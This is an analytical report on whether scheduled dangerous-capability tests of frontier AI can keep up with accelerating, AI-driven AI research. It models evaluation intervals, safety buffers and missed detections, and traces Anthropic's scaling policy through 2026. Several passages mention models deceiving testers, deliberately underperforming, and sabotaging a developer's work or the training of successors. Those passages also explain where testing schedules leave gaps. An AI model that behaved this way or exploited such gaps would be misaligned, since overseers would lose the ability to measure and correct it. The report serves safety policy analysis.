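# Can periodic evaluations of frontier AI models keep up with an intelligence explosion?

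## What evaluation schedules are for, and what would outrun them

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. They run full tests before releasing a model, every few months, or whenever training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has risen by a certain factor. The evaluation interval is the time, or the rise in compute, that a policy allows between two full tests of a developer's models.

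Testing at intervals makes sense only if models change slowly enough for the last result to remain a fair guide to the model in use. That may not be true in an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of one describe AI systems that can do AI research building better successors, which then do the research faster, so the time between model generations shrinks.

### What the tests look for

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions, distinguishes them from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model tends to use its abilities to cause harm.

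The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers typically check whether a model can assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research and development on its own. The ability to do AI research harms nobody directly, but a model that has it could make all the other dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

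The test that takes the least work is to compare a new model with one the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, testers look for bottlenecks, which are skills that experts believe ordinary people would need to cause a catastrophe but lack. Laboratory technique is one such skill, and it remains a bottleneck if the model cannot guide a novice through a laboratory protocol. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate the threat by recruiting novices to work through a harmless stand-in for the main steps of an attack. It gives the model to only some of them and compares how often each group succeeds.

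A reassuring result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones. Similarly, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that a model with an internet connection can do more than the same model without one, and probably needs stricter tests.

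Companies connect test results to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Some policies list the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches a threshold, while others require a second assessment, with safeguards switched on, of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same order for hacking ability, in which the company first finds that a model has reached the threshold and then manages the risk.

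Response time runs from a test result to working safeguards or a pause. To allow for it, a developer can set its alarm at a capability level below the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. The faster capabilities grow, the less time a given buffer provides.

### Why companies do not test all the time

Full tests are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum reported in April 2025 that developers could complete a comparison on mostly automated benchmarks within days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings were worrying. Such work needs compute and people with scarce knowledge, including red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Threat simulations take so many resources that the Forum doubted developers could run one for every model, and suggested using them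 periodically to gauge the general state of risk. It also expected automation to shorten the whole process.

Testing earlier does not always help either. A model partway through development may do badly on a benchmark only because it has not yet had fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how it responds to requests. A low score at that stage is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

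The other reason for intervals is that progress used to be slow enough. When new frontier models arrived many months apart, and each was a moderate improvement on the last, a company lost little by waiting for the next scheduled test. The Forum recommends lighter assessment for incremental improvements, and earlier and more thorough assessment for large, rapid jumps, which may bring abilities that previous versions lacked. This advice suits slow progress well but is hard to follow when progress is fast, because the thorough tests take longest and a company would need them when it had the least time to run them.

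### What sets off a test

A policy can tie its tests to compute, to the calendar, or to an event.

Under a compute trigger, a developer tests again once its newest model's training compute exceeds that of the last fully tested model by a chosen factor. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a company knows before training begins roughly how much it will use. Some developers also exempt models trained with fewer than a set number of arithmetic operations, unless a model is specialised in a worrying way, for instance through training mainly on biological sequences.

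The word "compute" hides an ambiguity that matters a great deal here. Raw compute is the amount of calculation actually used to train a model. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = raw compute × algorithmic gain

Suppose a company trained its last fully tested model with 100 units of raw compute. Its next model uses 200 units, and its researchers have found methods that reach the same result with a third of the compute. The new model's effective compute is 200 × 3 = 600 of the old units. A policy that requires a test after a fivefold rise would cover this model if it measured effective compute, which rose sixfold, but not if it measured raw compute, which only doubled. If the company instead kept every training run at 100 units and improved only its algorithms, its models could become far more capable without ever triggering a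 test based on raw compute.

Effective compute is therefore the better measure of progress that comes from software, but it is harder to determine than raw compute, which can be counted. Effective compute also depends on the algorithmic gain, an estimate of how much more calculation the old methods would have needed for the same performance. Two competent teams could disagree about that estimate, especially when a new method produces something the old ones might never have reached.

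A calendar trigger avoids the estimate. The company tests every set number of months, regardless of what it has trained, so the tests also capture gains from better tools and prompts that accumulate without a new training run. The drawback is that if progress speeds up, more of it happens between tests.

Event triggers tie evaluations to a company's own activity, such as the end of a training run, a public release, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that tests at checkpoints could become important for future advanced models. Under such a rule, a company that produces models twice as often will test twice as often, provided its testers can keep up. But release is a poor trigger for a model that is used privately first.

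Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. It adds little to some dangers. A novice who wants help with a weapon, for example, cannot get it from a model that only the company's staff can reach. Other dangers can arise before release. The Frontier Model Forum lists models that take unexpected actions even in controlled settings, models able to deceive their testers, and abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated adversary stole the model during training. Eighteen months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put the matter more strongly in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It judged that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development itself.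 A model that does AI research can also have its full effect on the pace of progress without any customer using it.

Whatever the regular schedule, a policy can add an off-cycle trigger, a condition that calls for an assessment before the next scheduled one. These triggers usually rely on what the Forum calls leading indicators, which are measurements that take few resources and run during training, such as benchmark scores or perplexity (how well a model predicts text). A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to investigate at once, though the company still has to run the full assessment. In 2025 only some developers had begun to build dashboards that would show such jumps in real time, and the Forum conceded that nobody could yet reliably predict what a given rise in a benchmark score would mean for real-world ability.

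### The feedback loop

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than these tests. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later considered how fast such a process would run, quotes Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's full sentence, as Gizmodo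 records, adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, in which case progress could be slow. Good also started with a machine already far above human level, so his argument leaves out the period that matters most for testing, when AI systems go from helping researchers to replacing them.

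Recent versions start with less capable systems. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, begin with systems that help people write code, analyse papers and generate training data. They then consider systems that might automate the entire cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new AI systems. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of the people who design, build and test AI systems. Eth and Davidson argue that it could produce a runaway loop even without additional chips. From here on, an intelligence explosion means accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. It is software-only if the stock of chips does not need to grow. A trigger set in raw compute fails completely in a software-only explosion.

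Part of this loop already exists. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. If the whole process ran without human intervention, it would be what many researchers call recursive self-improvement. AISI is uncertain whether progress will speed up or slow down, but it is concerned that a speed-up could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. It adds that as AI systems take over more of the research, each generation has more influence on its successor.

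People disagree about how significant present use is. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations, that today's AI assistance is the start of Good's loop or that it is something more mundane. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts several modest activities as self-improvement alongside AI research itself, such as models revising their own answers and training on data they generated. A company could do a lot of these modest activities without an intelligence explosion.

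In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio doubts that the loop of recursive self-improvement can close. Salvaggio argues that recent gains are concentrated in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers there, and that much of research offers no such check. The essay cites an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to a 2026 conference, and those scientists graded the agents' attempts. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback, and recognising when to abandon an approach and start again. This is good evidence that the models in the experiment could not run research unaided, but weaker evidence about the speed of research, because AI that does only the engineering can still shorten the wait between one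 human idea and the next.

The blogger Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI must more than double the pace of research work to double overall progress, because progress also depends on compute and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase, and because easy discoveries come first. To distinguish progress from the pace of research work, this report defines the software speed-up as how many times faster algorithms improve than they did before AI contributed much to the work.

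Evaluators also need a measure of ability, and a common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The tasks in such tests tend to be self-contained and easy to check, unlike most research. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that because a large gap separates these benchmark tasks from real AI research, success on them can serve as "an early warning sign". The warning comes early only if models take a while to progress from succeeding on the benchmarks to doing real research.

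### The question in exact terms

If AI systems become able to do the work of human AI researchers and later far exceed them, can a schedule of evaluations give a warning early enough for the developer, or a government, to act before the systems reach that second stage?

The hardest case for a schedule is a model that reaches the first point the day after a full test. The company then waits one evaluation interval for the next test, takes time to run and interpret it, and needs the response time to put safeguards in place or stop. The schedule succeeds if these three periods add up to less time than the model takes to get from the first point to the second. A safety buffer can help by triggering the response before the model reaches the first point, as long as the tests can detect that the model is getting close.

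Only the first of the three periods, the interval between tests, can shrink automatically. If that interval is measured by a rise in effective compute, faster progress brings the next test sooner. It does not shorten a two-week assessment or the months it may take to build a new security system, unless AI speeds up that work too.

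## How much progress fits between two tests

Checking whether a testing schedule is fast enough requires a unit for the safety buffer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two units in use, a rise in effective compute and a number of months. Months are easier to picture, but a six-month buffer is partly a forecast, because it depends on how fast the models will improve. A buffer of 6x in effective compute avoids that forecast. It means that models at the alarm level would become dangerous after a further sixfold rise in effective compute.

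### The buffer condition

Let g be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. In the worst case a model reaches the alarm level just after a full test, and the schedule works if

g^(T + D + R) ≤ B

Here T is the evaluation interval, D is the time it takes to run and interpret the test, and R is the response time, all in years. B is the safety buffer. The left side gives the growth in effective compute over the whole wait. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a limit on time:

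T + D + R ≤ log B / log g

The right side is how long the buffer lasts. If yearly growth rises from 9x to 81x, log g doubles and the buffer lasts half as long. To keep its old timetable, a developer must then square its buffer, from 6x to 36x. But with a bigger buffer, the alarm goes off for weaker models, so the developer has to pay for safeguards earlier.

### A worked example

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, gives an illustrative baseline: in one year compute grows 3x and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 9x. The software speed-up, s, fits in easily. Algorithms that improve s times as fast make s ordinary years of gains in one year, which multiplies efficiency by 3^s. If raw compute still grows 3x a year, then

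g = 3 × 3^s = 3^(1 + s)

The table below is this report's own calculation from that baseline. The 4x rise, the six-month interval and the 6x buffer come from earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, though no single version included all three.

| Software speed-up (s) | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 4x rise | Growth in six months | Time to use up a 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
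| 1 (no speed-up) | 9x | 7.6 months | 3x | 9.8 months |
| 2 | 27x | 5.0 months | about 5x | 6.5 months |
| 5 | 729x | 2.5 months | 27x | 3.3 months |
| 10 | about 177,000x | 1.4 months | about 420x | 1.8 months |

With no speed-up, a developer that tests every six months has almost four months left to test and respond. At s = 2 it has about two weeks. Above about s = 2.3, the six-month interval alone is longer than the buffer. If testing and response together take two months, the schedule fails above about s = 1.5. At s = 10 the buffer is shorter than those two months, so the schedule would fail even if a test began the moment a model reached the alarm level.

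In its footnote, Anthropic also calculates that doubled progress would mean 81x a year instead of 9x. If raw compute still grows 3x a year, that corresponds to s = 3 and a 9x rise every six months. A six-month schedule with a 6x buffer would therefore fail before progress had actually doubled. Under the policy, a doubling is one sign that AI research has crossed a capability threshold, provided that automation plausibly explains much of it, but Anthropic can also act on a doubling that it only expects.

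Holding s constant makes the testing schedule look more adequate than it is, because s would rise between tests in an intelligence explosion. If s climbs steadily from 1 to 5 over six months, effective compute grows 9x, three times as much as the developer would have forecast on the day of the last test.

### Why the trigger matters

Now suppose the developer tests after a 4x rise in raw compute. On the same baseline, that takes about 15 months, however fast the software improves. Effective compute grows by 4^(1 + s) in that time, which is 16x with no speed-up (s = 1), 64x at s = 2 and about 4 million-fold at s = 10. Progress might well hit some limit before reaching the last figure, but the trigger fails even with no speed-up, because 16x is far beyond a 6x buffer.

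*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds based on raw compute because it is quantifiable and frontier training requires it, whereas dangerous-capability tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for. The paper concedes that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and suggests using broad capability tests to recalibrate the threshold. That could work when progress is slow, but at s = 10 the compute needed, and therefore the right threshold, would fall by a factor of 2.5 every month. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses raw compute only as an initial filter for models that need closer scrutiny. This seems the better use, since a filter for which models to test does not have to determine when to retest them.

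Some evidence suggests that efficiency already matters more than it did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a METR staff member, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to be in compute efficiency rather than the amount of compute.

If the developer instead tests after every rise in effective compute by a factor F, the condition becomes

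F × g^(D + R) ≤ B

The interval T no longer matters, but D and R still do. With F = 4 and B = 6, effective compute can grow only 1.5x during testing and response. That allows 2.2 months with no speed-up, about six weeks at s = 2, three weeks at s = 5 and 12 days at s = 10. In 2025 a bottleneck assessment could take a couple of weeks, so at s = 10 the time would run out before anyone began to respond.

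The developer could choose a smaller F. Testing after every 2x rise would leave 33 days instead of 12 at s = 10, but a new full test would be due every three weeks, often before the developer had finished responding to the last one.

### How well can anyone measure effective compute?

All of this assumes that the developer knows its effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, explains how researchers estimate the contribution of better algorithms. Some measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls from one model to the next. Others fit a statistical model to compute, ability and release date. Across studies, the estimates and their error bars range from 1.1x to 300x a year. The essay's best guess is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x.

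This uncertainty affects the testing schedule. If raw compute grows 3x a year, a 4x rise in effective compute takes about nine months at the low end of Epoch AI's range, five months at its best guess and a little over three at the high end. The best guess implies a 5.5x rise in six months, which would use up nearly all of a 6x buffer even if AI doesn't speed up progress any further.

A developer can do better than outsiders, who often have to guess how much compute a model took to train. But even with better records, the gain from an algorithm would be hard to measure because it can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured progress came from such scale-dependent changes, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the comparison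 that Epoch AI reproduces, the switch gave a gain of 6.3x for training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26x for runs of 3 × 10^16. Those runs are tiny by current standards, so the figures for frontier scale are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters little in practice. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow much less in that time than they did over the decade that the historical studies cover. If so, a company could run an effective-compute trigger tolerably well from one test to the next, though errors would still build up over many tests. Scale dependence also complicates the formula for g, which treats raw compute and algorithms as separate, because some algorithmic gains would not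 arrive if training runs stopped growing.

### When the tests miss

The buffer condition assumes that a test notices every model above the alarm level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) dropped that assumption in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* and modelled how late the alarm would come if tests were imperfect.

Their model puts all dangers on one scale, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. The true level of the frontier models, y_t, rises over time, and nobody observes it directly. Evaluators have tests aimed at each level, and the test sensitivity, r(y), is how readily the tests around level y detect a model that has reached it. Tests aimed above the true level always come back negative, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test comes back positive, which makes it a lower bound on the true level.

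From these assumptions it follows that the tests miss the crossing of a threshold y* with probability

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. If sensitivity is a constant k, the probability of a miss is exp(−k(y_t − y*)). A miss is certain at the moment of crossing, when y_t − y* is zero, and detection becomes more likely only as the models move further past the threshold. So in this mathematical model, an alarm set exactly at the dangerous level always goes off late, however often the developer tests.

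How late the tests detect that a model has crossed a danger threshold depends on how sensitive they are. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. In their first example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. The expected delay is 0.5 steps with the more sensitive set and 1.5 with the less sensitive one, which also has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing entirely. They then assume that sensitivity collapses above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The chance of a miss rises to 40% for the less sensitive set but is only about 10% for the more sensitive one. If the threshold is also above level 6, the chance exceeds 80% for both.

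Putting all the effort into tests above the threshold does not help much, because evaluators then see little of the trend leading up to it, and the danger can surprise them before they have prepared a response. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a market in which competition steadily cuts investment in new tests. The early tests track the danger well for a while, which is reassuring, but the models outgrow them just past the threshold.

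The model also suggests that a developer would gain little by testing twice as often without writing harder tests. Results persist from one generation of AI models to the next, so only tests aimed at newly reached levels provide new information. Such tests may be getting more difficult to write. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

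Missed detections use up part of the buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's tests don't flag a model until it has twice the effective compute of the alarm level. This leaves only 3x of a 6x buffer. Even if AI progress doesn't speed up, a six-month interval between tests uses all of that and leaves no time for testing or response.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests can give false positives, the most serious risks may come from several abilities in combination, and models may deliberately underperform. They also found that the scores reported in published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, were not enough to work out r(y). Their percentages therefore don't estimate the chance that any actual company will miss a threshold. The more useful result is the exponential form, which makes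 gaps in the tests just above a threshold so damaging.

### Equal steps in compute, unequal steps in danger

Effective compute is only a loose proxy for dangerous ability. The clearest evidence comes from pretraining loss, which some developers would like to use as a common yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

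The mismatch between loss and capability lasted for years. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that, over much of that period, the best score on its index of general capability rose almost twice as fast as before. A trigger based on loss would not have gone off during this acceleration. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress was multiplying effective compute by about 4.5 a year overall, but by somewhat less than 3 if one counted only improvements in loss.

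*Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a large margin of safety because a tested model can become more dangerous if it is later given new scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Part of B therefore has to cover improvements that involve no new training.

Another simplification is to assume smooth growth, when companies train distinct models and progress can arrive in lumps. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better algorithms both reduce loss, so this doesn't mean that software progress became seven times as fast. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years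 of ordinary human research came together in one model around March 2026. If gw is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence about automated research than it seems, but evaluators still had to deal with two years of gains at once.

Limiting training can also make progress come in sudden jumps. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that if companies stop training models that reach lower loss but keep improving their algorithms, they accumulate unused gains. A company that later abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly.

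If a new model has more than six times the effective compute of its predecessor, the old model can be below the alarm level and the new one above the dangerous level, with no model in between. A rule that calls for more tests after such a jump takes effect too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer on these grounds, arguing that a jump may already be larger than the safeguards can handle by the time anyone notices it. Testing checkpoints during training would divide the jump into smaller steps, though low scores before fine-tuning are weak evidence of safety.

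## Anthropic's schedule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its own models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic has revised this Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since September 2023. The revisions replaced numerical triggers for tests with a schedule for reports and the company's own judgement.

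| Version | Compute trigger | Calendar trigger | Off-cycle trigger | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Test after every 4x rise in effective compute | Test every 3 months | None | 6x |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full test after a 4x rise | Full test after 6 months of fine-tuning and similar gains | At one officer's discretion | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | None | Report every 3–6 months | Analysis of a much more capable public model, or of a riskier internal model within 30 days | None |
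| 3.4 (July 2026) | None | Report every 3–6 months, on models as of a date up to 30 days earlier | As in 3.0, with different conditions for internal models | None |

### Version 1.0: every 4x and every three months

Anthropic (2023) designed version 1.0 of its policy to address the risk that a model could cross a dangerous level before anyone had finished testing it, since developers train models in a few large steps and serious tests take a long time. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. All of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and Anthropic tested for warning signs of ASL-3, at which a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

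Anthropic promised to run these tests "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training" and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

Anthropic aimed for a 6x safety buffer, larger than the 4x interval between evaluations so that training could continue during testing. If the plan worked, the company would stop training when a model had only just crossed the warning threshold, before it became dangerous.

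If safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would by default pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would resume only once the required security measures were in place. If the model had already reached ASL-3, the company would immediately restrict access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Pausing by default kept the response time short, because a company can halt a training run much faster than it can build a new security system.

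In 2023 Anthropic expected to test models more often as they became more dangerous, but the interval between tests got longer. It had suggested that higher safety levels might require a test after every 2x rise, or a larger buffer, and it had planned to consider more frequent tests if a model ever overshot a level.

The compute trigger had a weakness from the start. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from how capabilities grew with scale, and it gave loss on test data as an example of a measure. Loss can stay almost flat while models improve, as later happened at OpenAI, so a developer that relied on loss alone might have caught the progress only through the three-month rule.

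### The late round and version 2.0

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described which tests took the most time. Question-and-answer tests were quick to run but could be a poor guide to real-world risk. Trials that compared people using a model with people using a search engine took much longer, because they needed expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics. Tests that let a model act on its own in a realistic virtual environment were among the hardest to build. If a task involved the open internet, someone also had to review by hand how the model had used its tools.

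By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that three months was too short. It reported on its page of policy updates that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. The extra days had given its teams time to improve elicitation, the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. Such omissions make a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

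A three-day delay helped, but that is weak evidence for adding three months to the interval. Anthropic gave a better reason in the policy's changelog, where it explained that the quarterly deadline had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This fits the mathematical model by Bova and colleagues, in which testing more often achieves little unless somebody also writes harder tests. A longer interval is therefore an improvement if staff spend the extra time improving the tests.

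Anthropic also admitted that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future. An intelligence explosion is one situation where it would need them, but the policy no longer required them.

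In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the 6x figure, kept the 4x trigger and doubled the calendar interval. Staff would run preliminary tests routinely, and a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in relevant domains corresponded to a 4x rise in effective compute, or if "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

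Ideally, testing and the resulting decision would take about a month after a model met one of these conditions. Even with no software speed-up, a month is nearly half the time between a 4x trigger and the end of a 6x buffer. Instead of using the buffer, testers would informally forecast how much scores might rise before the next full round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready.

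In version 2.0, Anthropic also planned to use a better measure than loss on general text. During pretraining, it would track effective compute on material relevant to the dangers, such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question. It had no good measure for gains from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, so it counted those in months. The trigger that would come sooner as progress sped up therefore mainly covered pretraining, and much of the rest depended on a fixed six months.

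Another rule in version 2.0 did more to protect against slow tests. If Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it. A company under such a rule doesn't have to wait for a clear result before it strengthens its safeguards.

### Version 3.0: from tests to reports

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some models. On 10 February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had already committed to doing the same for later, clearly stronger models.

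Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

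This is direct evidence that testing can fall behind even without an intelligence explosion. The most informative test already took longer to run than the time between models, and changing the evaluation interval would not fix that. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as version 2.0 required, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

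In the announcement, Anthropic also gave political reasons for the rewrite. It said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that it doubted it could meet the strictest security standards alone. The announcement gave no separate reason for dropping the 4x and six-month triggers.

Anthropic replaced them with Risk Reports, which it said it would publish "every 3-6 months." A Risk Report describes the evaluations of each model it covers and the safeguards in use, and gives the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. It is separate from a system card, which accompanies the release of a particular model. Version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to run tests after a set increase in effective compute or at a set stage of training.

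The rewrite also changed what would happen after a worrying result. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked the right safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. It separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and firmly committed to delay only in a few situations, such as when it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of everyone else. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Without a pause as the default, executives have to decide how to respond after the evidence arrives, which adds to the response time.

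### Version 3.4: the coverage date and the 30-day clock

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover every model that was public when the report was published. Under version 3.4, each report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be thorough and to stay useful for several months, which was easier if staff did not have to add very recent changes at short notice. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses models as of 15 July. It was out by 14 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

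Using a coverage date raises the regular cycle's longest possible wait for a public analysis of a new model from about six months, under version 3.0, to about seven. Suppose Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after a coverage date and publishes the report for that date 30 days later. That report need not cover the model, and the next one may not come out for another six months.

An internal model is in scope if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from automated research or "high-stakes misalignment", and if those risks significantly exceed those of the models in a previous Risk Report. High-stakes misalignment covers AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, for instance by manipulating how the company trains their successors. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research must count as in scope.

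Version 3.0 had a broader rule. It covered internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models, including any kind of risk listed in the policy, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. Under the narrower list, a dangerous ability in biology would not by itself bring an internal model into scope. That makes some sense, since outsiders can't query an internal model, but someone could still steal it.

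Anthropic now compares a model with those it has already analysed, which has the advantage that a series of small improvements can add up to a significant difference. The old trigger had the same advantage because it counted from the last tested model, but it also set a numerical threshold of 4x. Version 3.4 does not define how large a difference is significant.

Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than every model it has publicly analysed for such risks.

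The internal trigger has recently become more important. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. While that pause lasts, the release trigger will rarely if ever apply. Any public report beyond the regular ones will depend on Anthropic deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier than its predecessors.

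### Who starts the clock

The 30-day rule improves on a fixed schedule in one respect. If Anthropic built a much riskier model every two months, it would have to publish an analysis every two months, even if the next Risk Report was half a year away. The rule doesn't require proof of danger, since it applies to any model that "could pose" the risks in question.

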